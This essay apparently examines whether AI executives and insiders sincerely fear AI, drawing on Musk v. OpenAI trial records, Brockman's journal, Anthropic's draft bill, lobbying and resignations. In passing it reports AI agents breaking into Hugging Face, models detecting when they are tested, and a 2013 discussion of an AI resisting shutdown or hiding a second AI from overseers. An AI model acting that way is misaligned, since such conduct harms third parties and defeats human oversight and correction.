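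Nathan Leamer complained to Moynihan of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer runs Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to Leading the Future, so he belongs to a similar ecosystem himself. Both camps have rich donors, friendly experts and advertising budgets, and both say the other is drowning out ordinary people.

### Money that someone did hide

Secret funding is different, because the public cannot take a sponsor's interests into account without knowing who the sponsor is. The clearest proven case involves FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was one of effective altruism's biggest benefactors. In 2023 Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions. FTX's money had gone to candidates under his name and a colleague's. This was a real conspiracy, but it was largely meant to influence cryptocurrency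 rules, and there is no sign that the donors used it to spread fear of AI.

OpenAI also kept some funding quiet. In December 2024 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. The arrangement gave people reason to question OpenAI's impressive score on the test, although it didn't show that the score was false.

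In October 2026 The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to a request for comment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network's main donors are public, so the unanswered question seems to be where the money went, which invoices and contracts could show.

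Safety groups face a similar complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) objects to groups that call themselves independent while taking money from Anthropic's allies. A group that assesses Anthropic should tell its readers if its donors own part of the company, even if a reporter could find this out with some effort.

American law makes it hard to rule out hidden donors on either side. Super PACs have to name their contributors, but the advocacy nonprofits that work alongside them usually don't. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group backed by technology workers, raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and an advocacy nonprofit. Anthropic chose to announce its gift to Public First's nonprofit, but another donor could have given to a similar group anonymously.

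## Whether private records and lobbying match the public statements

Donor records can show who paid for a warning about AI, but not whether the person who gave it believed it. Private papers are better evidence of belief, since people write more freely when they don't expect outsiders to read them. What a company's lobbyists ask for is evidence of how much the company will give up for the sake of that belief. Each of the four accounts predicts something different:

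| Account | Private papers | Lobbying and business conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders secretly expect collapse | More fear than they admit in public, and plans to survive | Preparations for escape, and little effort to win rules that might prevent the disaster |
| The warnings are a commercial plot | Little fear, or discussion of how to profit from other people's | Support for rules that hurt rivals, and resistance to rules that bind the company itself |
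| Leaders are sincere and race under pressure | Much the same fear as in public, along with fear of rivals | Support for strict rules that bind every company equally |
| The critics are the conspiracy | Donors or rivals directing the warnings | Lobbying that follows the donors' instructions |

Private records that show greed wouldn't refute the view that leaders are sincere about the danger, because people can want to get rich and also fear what they are building. Evidence that they privately treated the danger as a story for the public would count heavily against that view.

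### A trial that ended on a deadline

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had promised him a nonprofit and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. It made public the founders' emails, Brockman's private journal and the sworn testimony of former executives.

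On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. So the court never decided whether the founders broke their promises. Musk wrote on social media that he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

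Neither side chose its exhibits to give a fair picture of what the founders thought about AI's dangers. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued he was mainly trying to undermine a rival. OpenAI had already published selected old emails that made Musk look bad.

### Fear of AI in the founders' emails

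In 2015, Altman publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. On 25 May that year, he wrote privately to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from public records. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people building it would earn what they might at a start-up. He said they would aggressively support regulation. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

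AI leaders still justify building AI this way in public, and Altman was making the argument privately more than six months before OpenAI existed.

Musk was at least as worried. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that DeepMind, the Google lab led by Demis Hassabis, was "causing me extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

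On openness, the private plans of OpenAI's founders did differ from their public ones. The company's launch announcement in December 2015 said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Less than a month later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" (Fortune, 2024). But Sutskever's stated reason for becoming less open was that publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI, a concern raised in the Scott Alexander blog post he was responding to.

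These emails are some evidence that the founders were sincere, since they expressed the same fears in private as in public. But Altman was writing to a rich man who was afraid of AI and whose money he wanted, so he had a reason to sound afraid too.

In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk an email titled "Honest Thoughts". It is better evidence because they risked losing their biggest donor by sending it. OpenAI was then discussing a for-profit company with Musk. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they told him the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that he had shown how much such control mattered to him. People who thought AGI was only a slogan would have had less reason to send that message. They might still have sent it, since control of a promising company is worth arguing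 over even if its product is harmless.

Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to look for an email in which Altman called the danger a useful story, because it would have helped them show that the charitable mission was a sham. No such email appears in the reporting on the trial. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all real plots would have left one among the papers the lawyers obtained. Its absence would then halve the odds of a plot, and someone who had thought a plot 5 percent likely would now put it at about 2.6 percent. Even that small drop may be too generous to OpenAI, because most of the widely reported emails date from 2015 to 2018, before ChatGPT, when the company had little to advertise.

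### Money and control

Brockman kept his journal for himself, so he wasn't writing to impress donors. During the negotiations with Musk he wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Fortune (2026) dates these notes to September 2017, while Local News Matters places the question about money in August. OpenAI acknowledged the journal was real and published a rebuttal of some of Musk's claims about it, but the rebuttal did not address those lines, according to Tom's Hardware.

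Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not given most of it to the company's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Altman, by contrast, told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

The journal shows that Brockman was thinking about a personal fortune while OpenAI was a charity, but not that he had stopped worrying about AI or had ever thought the danger was imaginary. Musk's lawyers picked out passages on money and on Musk because those were the subjects of the lawsuit, so the least guarded writing in the case also does little to prove that the founders were afraid of AI.

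Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). This suggests that money wasn't his main motive, because nobody could count on a small nonprofit to make him rich. His stake is now worth about $7 billion, more than a thousand times that annual salary. He couldn't have foreseen that sum, but Altman's email shows that the founders had considered start-up-style pay from the beginning, so he gave up a little less than it seems.

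The disputes over control help explain why people who feared AI would race to build it. Musk feared that Hassabis would control AI, and Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk would. Altman testified that the founders didn't think one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a team cuts its precautions only if it minds a rival winning. The emails suggest that these founders minded a great deal, and that they distrusted each other as well as their competitors.

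Musk took part in the commercial plans himself. On 15 September 2017 he created a company called Open Artificial Technologies as a possible future structure for OpenAI. OpenAI says that he wanted majority equity and full control, and walked away when he didn't get them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account, but the new company's registration supports part of it. Musk also argued for attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which he called the only path that could hope to compete with Google.

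Brockman and Sutskever also expressed doubts about Altman in the same "Honest Thoughts" email, saying they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with him for nearly two years and could read his messages and question him whenever they liked. If they couldn't tell what drove him, a columnist who has seen a few interviews shouldn't be confident of knowing.

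### What they told each other

Brockman's notes are most damaging on the question of his honesty. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI adviser who was close to Musk, told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the nonprofit structure. Fortune reports that Brockman and Altman met Musk on 6 November and assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," he added, referring to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited this passage when she sent the case to trial.

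That passage could be read in Brockman's favor, as a reminder to himself not to make a promise he might break. Another entry is harder to excuse. He wrote that Musk would be right to say that "we weren't honest with him in the end", because they still hoped to set up a for-profit company without Musk. According to *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu, 2026), Brockman told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, sixteen months after the meeting.

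Other witnesses described Altman as dishonest with colleagues. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence to show the board a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but changed sides within days and publicly regretted his part in the firing.

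Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, Futurism's *Under Oath* reports.

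Sutskever and Murati are not fully independent witnesses. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his memo to the board came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of what she told him. Both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Still, both testified under oath, and Murati was describing conversations she had taken part in.

If Murati is right about Altman, people should give less weight to whatever he says about AI, including his reassurances. Her testimony also weakens the theory that AI leaders save the truth for private conversation. Someone who tells different people opposite things is no more reliable in private than in public, so a friend's report of a conversation with Altman wouldn't reveal what he believes.

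### Dario Amodei in 2013

The best early record of Dario Amodei's opinions is the transcript of a meeting on 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting to question the strategy of Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published the 62-page transcript the following January, edited for clarity and privacy. Amodei knew he was being recorded, but he had no AI company to promote at the time.

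People who defend his sincerity often mention this meeting. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows him taking the subject seriously, but he spent much of the day arguing that the danger was smaller than Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky described an AI that makes people happy by making them smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers the universe with smiling faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would first make some basic mistake about how the world works and fail before they threatened anyone.

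He also expected engineers to find ways of limiting an AI's power to manipulate its users, such as restricting how much it could remember between questions or having it print out its plans for people to check. Yudkowsky replied that a plan might be too long for anyone to understand, or might include a second AI under a harmless name. Amodei thought the central disagreement was about transparency, meaning how hard it would be to see what an AI was doing and how much effort people would put into trying.

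Amodei was stricter about shutting down an AI than many people are now. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a question-answering AI that claims the earth will be destroyed in 19 years if anyone switches it off. "If that's really true, no matter what, we should still shut it off," Amodei said. He explained that people would need very high confidence in the AI's values and honesty to leave it on.

The transcript is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product, but much weaker evidence that he has always been as frightened as he now says he is. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) describes him as concerned about AI risk in July 2017, when he was working at OpenAI. He told the blogger that the most valuable safety research also helped solve present-day problems, and that people could work on it like any other machine learning. That is a comfortable belief for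 someone whose lab is also making AI more capable, though it may well be true.

Amodei's alarm grew over the same years as his wealth, but AI was also becoming much more powerful, so the timing alone doesn't show which of the two changed his mind. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor with no company to promote, had not been especially worried before but also became alarmed as the models improved.

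Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, so the future head of a lab and the future head of its field's main donor were discussing AI together in 2013. Someone who believes the critics are a conspiracy might focus on that connection, but the two men were mostly telling Yudkowsky he was wrong, and they then let him publish the discussion.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Lobbying shows how much a company will risk for its stated beliefs. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The text was last edited on 29 September (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), 17 days after Amodei's essay urging the industry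 to slow down.

The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could halt the model for 45 days, and no other agency could suspend it.

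According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would examine the labs' models under the draft bill. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reports that in June Anthropic had told Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Whether the bill contradicts that position depends on how rigorous it is.

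Safety advocates thought it was not. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, but it sets standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

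Hashim also objects to the court procedure. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law, because it would also stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

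The requirement that a risk be "imminent" fits badly with Amodei's own warnings. If the Commerce Department thought a model had a one in a thousand chance of escaping and killing everyone, the expected loss would be about eight million lives, far more than the draft's threshold of 50. But a judge could reasonably decide that such an unlikely event was not imminent. The procedure seems better suited to a known flaw that someone is about to exploit than to an unlikely catastrophe.

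*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. He said that the draft put the company's public proposals into legal language because lawmakers had asked for them as a bill, and that some ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to include. He took the damage threshold from California law. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse.

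Mowshowitz replied that workplace safety is a poor comparison because a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He said workplace regulators can already get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He also said an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information inside the lab.

Anthropic had a particular reason to fear government power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious administration. A sincere company could reasonably want courts to restrain officials who had treated it that way. But the draft would also restrain officials in their dealings with every other developer, including any that Anthropic considers reckless.

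The details also don't fit the usual charge of regulatory capture. The draft would spare most start-ups because it uses a revenue test of $500 million and a threshold of 10^25 computing operations to decide which companies and models it covers. Hashim considers its provisions on security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would have had little reason to add those provisions.

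Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic soon promised to rewrite the section on state law, which it admitted was "not precise enough". Cimino said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He was also willing to reconsider the damage threshold.

In November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei went further than the leaked draft, which dealt only with a model's release or use. He proposed evaluators inside the labs, mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. These proposals match the fears he describes more closely. But writing an essay takes less effort than pushing for a bill, so what Anthropic's lobbyists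 now propose to Congress will be better evidence of how committed the company is to these ideas.

### OpenAI on audits and licenses

In September 2026, the New York legislator Alex Bores wrote that technology companies have a long history of telling the public one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite". His example was OpenAI's effort, reported by Axios, to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

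OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that the company did not yet have such a policy. This reply does not address Bores's accusation, because a company can adopt safeguards voluntarily and still lobby against a law that would require them.

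Bores isn't a neutral witness, since OpenAI's president had helped fund the super PAC that spent millions to defeat him. But his accusation is specific enough for others to check. Massachusetts requires lobbyists to report which bills they worked on and what position they took. Those reports wouldn't include every private request to soften a clause, so the best evidence would be the amendments that OpenAI's lobbyists proposed.

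In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. The following month TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company had argued that GPT-3, its large general-purpose model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Someone can favor licenses for future models and still think that a current one is not high-risk, so this doesn't quite amount to hypocrisy. But the public heard only the request for regulation until TIME obtained the documents.

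By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, telling senators that requiring government approval before releasing AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. His reversal may have been self-interested, but he made it openly.

A company that really is racing under competitive pressure should welcome an audit requirement more than most rules, because it would apply to its rivals too. If OpenAI tried to defeat the state proposals, it should be able to say what was wrong with them and which version it would accept. Audits can be badly designed, and a different one in each state could waste a lot of effort. Such objections would be more believable if OpenAI published them with its own draft proposal.

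### The money at stake

OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the trial and was moving toward what could be one of the largest share offerings in history. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, so OpenAI was spending about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

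Those losses are another reason to be cautious about Altman's statement in September that safety work would keep OpenAI from going public in 2026. A company losing this much might prefer to wait for better financial results anyway.

Thousands of lesser-known employees have a similar incentive because they own equity. An engineer whose savings are mostly in OpenAI shares will lose money if regulators delay a model, whatever she thinks about the risk of extinction.

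What companies tell investors is useful evidence, because investors want to hear about profits. OpenAI warned early on that people should view an investment in its for-profit arm "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. This fits sincere belief in a radical future better than ordinary salesmanship, although the warning could also have made the investment more exciting. But a world in which money hardly matters could be a paradise, so the warning is little evidence that OpenAI feared a catastrophe.

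Anthropic's early pitch to investors differed in tone from its public statements. In March 2023 the company published its views on safety, saying that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it had held back its chatbot Claude until Claude's lead over other released models had narrowed. A month later TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic fundraising document. In it, the company described a planned model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

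Anthropic could defend both documents with the standard argument for racing. But someone who read only the public document would have thought Anthropic was competing reluctantly, and would not have known that it was offering investors a chance to back a permanent winner.

Formal share offerings create a better record. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its important risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. If a chief executive publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and the prospectus didn't mention that risk, investors would have reason to ask whether he believed his own estimate. Including the risk would be weaker evidence of his beliefs, because lawyers tend to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. It would be more informative to see whether the company told investors that it might delay a profitable model for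 safety reasons, and how it would decide.

### Hidden belief, weak commitment or self-interest

No reported record shows that an AI leader privately thinks the danger is imaginary, or privately expects a collapse that he denies in public. By contrast, Exxon's critics found internal forecasts that conflicted with what its chief executive said. In their private papers, OpenAI's founders mostly repeat their public fears, but they also worry about Musk, Google and money.

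Gaps between what developers say and what they do are easier to find. The best documented is between what Brockman and Altman reportedly told Musk about the nonprofit and what Brockman wrote in his journal. Ambition and a struggle for control are enough to explain it. The gap should make people less willing to rely on OpenAI's promises, especially about who will control the technology or share in the profits, but it doesn't make the company's warnings false.

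Anthropic's draft bill looks more like weak commitment than self-interest. The company wanted real rules on catastrophic risk but also protection from a government that had already blocked its models, and where the two conflicted, it often chose protection. Self-interest could produce the same draft, and there may be no sharp line between the two explanations. The company's willingness to revise the text is mildly encouraging, but it offered to do so only after the leak.

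The claim that OpenAI lobbied against audits is still unproven, though the company's earlier lobbying in Europe makes it easier to believe. If Bores is right, the reason is probably that companies dislike rules they can't control. Many companies that have never warned about extinction lobby in the same way.

The fewest private records are available for the period people now argue about most. The founders' emails are from OpenAI's early years, and Amodei's transcript is even older. Messages from September 2026 would be much more useful, and the subscribers' antitrust suit may eventually make some of them public.

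## What insiders have disclosed and what companies kept hidden

People who recently worked at the labs can describe some of what the court records leave out. Several have resigned publicly since 2024, and three of them testified to the New York City Council in October 2026. Most employees know only the part they work on, though readers tend to assume they know what the company knows.

### How much an insider's word is worth

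Suppose a nurse quits a hospital and tells reporters that its surgeons skip the safety checklist and that patients will die. She is a good witness on the checklist only if she worked in the operating rooms. If she gave up a pension to speak, she probably believes what she says, but she could still be mistaken. That is less likely if a second nurse, who has never met her, describes the same thing. Her prediction about deaths is only as good as her reasoning, and a statistician who has never entered the hospital might make a better one.

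The same questions apply to someone who leaves an AI lab: what they could see, what they lost by speaking, who else confirms the story, and whether a given statement is a report of fact or a forecast. A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may have been sincere and well placed, but the forecast was wrong.

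Some insiders with good access say little that anyone can check. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" in *Doom and Gloom*. Sharma gave up a senior job, which suggests that he meant the warning, but outsiders learned almost nothing about Anthropic from his letter.

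### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 was much more specific. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He was a researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, but he worked on making models more capable. He could see how quickly they were improving and hear how colleagues talked about it. He had less direct knowledge of the safety research and had been at Anthropic for only four months.

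*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

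He made several kinds of claim in his post, his interviews and his testimony to the council:

| Coxon's claim | Kind of claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone | Observation of colleagues | Two serving Anthropic researchers agreed publicly |
| Models know when someone is testing them | Observation of the technology | Labs have reported the same in their own published tests |
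| AI writes most of the labs' code, and staff no longer check it very carefully | Observation of working habits | The labs' internal review records could confirm or refute it |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgment | Depends on what a responsible company would do |
| Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Forecast | Arguments that outsiders can examine as well as he can |

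Coxon told CBS News (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, that AI was safe for people to use today but would become a threat as it grew more powerful. His job therefore gave him the least advantage in judging the most frightening part of his message. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023.

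His modest observations are more useful for judging motives. ABC News quotes him as saying that staff don't have time to think constantly about the risks, but that a conversation about them would come up around twice a week, wherever in the company someone worked. That is hard to reconcile with a workplace where everyone knows that talk of danger is a sales pitch, and it doesn't sound much like one where people are preparing for the end of the world.

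In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what pressure would make it do later. Someone who wanted to damage the company as much as possible would have left out the first point. Less than four weeks later, he told the council about the poorly checked code. The two statements are not easy to reconcile, though he may not count careless code review as compromising safety, or he may have meant only that he hadn't seen anyone do it to beat a rival.

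### The equity and the "marketing stunt"

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they can keep any of their shares. Coxon left after four months. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

Technology companies usually release a grant of shares in stages over about four years. If Anthropic does the same, he lost roughly an eighth of his grant by leaving two months early, and any other shares he gave up are ones that anyone would lose by quitting. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even an eighth of his grant might have been worth a lot.

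Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The denial alone is not evidence, since a participant in a stunt would also deny it. The timing is better evidence, because if he had wanted only publicity, he could have waited until November, kept the shares and posted the same message. Someone staging a stunt to help Anthropic's share sale would also be unlikely to accuse the company of gambling with people's lives and urge its researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down.

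The evidence suggests he meant what he said. He did gain fame, and he still owns equity in OpenAI, which could give him a motive to hurt Anthropic. But he attacked both companies and called for a slowdown that could cost OpenAI's shareholders money.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied within a day that "Jacob is correct here". He gave his estimate of more than 10 percent and wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but was "not clearly on track" to solve superintelligence alignment. Hubinger knows the research that Coxon mostly saw from a distance, and he was still working for the company when he replied.

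His reply is first-hand evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic fear extinction, and he is about as well placed as anyone to know whether the company has a plan. It adds much less support to the forecast, because two colleagues who read the same research will often reach the same number without either having measured anything.

Hubinger may also have risked less by speaking than it seems. Anthropic's reputation depends partly on being candid about danger, so it has more reason than, say, an airline to tolerate an employee who voices worries.

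Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If the warnings were a commercial plot, we would expect the opposite, with executives who knew better hiring junior researchers who sincerely feared the technology. Marks was giving his impression, not survey results, but he works with both groups.

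His remark and an exchange at the council hearing both give a little support to the suspicion that leaders are more worried in private than they sound in official settings. WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that she didn't know, and that she did not think it mattered "whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%". *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that none of the four gave a number. The companies' official representatives were more guarded than some of their colleagues, but they weren't protecting a secret, since Hubinger had published his own estimate a month earlier.

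### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, or about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

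Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so. He said he was embarrassed and should have known about the provision, but hadn't. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. OpenAI apologized, told former staff it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

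Records show that OpenAI required former employees to keep their written agreements with the company secret and threatened them with a large financial loss if they didn't. An outsider who complained in 2023 that former employees were strangely quiet would have been right to suspect a cause, but couldn't have known from the silence alone whether they were hiding a catastrophe or protecting their savings.

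In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also included promises not to disparage it. He said former employees were free to disclose these promises and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

Kokotajlo has also reported facts that others later confirmed. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first disputed this, then checked and admitted that the test had taken place. That should raise our confidence in what he says about events at OpenAI, but it has little bearing on his estimate, reported in the same article, of a 70 percent chance that AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

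Testifying under subpoena at the council hearing, he again mixed the two. He said OpenAI took "days" to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that today's safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later". People familiar with the investigation had given a longer delay of about a week, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. His duct tape remark is a prediction that will be tested as future models come out.

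### A document nobody outside can see

Alex Turner, the third former insider at the hearing, left Google DeepMind over military work. He testified that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

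He is unusually careful about the limits of his evidence. In his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says he quotes nobody's private words without permission and tells readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly." The 25 pages are easier to check than his memory of a conversation, because a document has a date and a recipient, and an investigator could ask Google for it. If his account is accurate, Google acted hastily and gave its own reviewers too little time. But Google might have had good reasons to reject his terms, and his account could be true without anyone having lied to the public.

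### From thirteen signatures to more than a thousand

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

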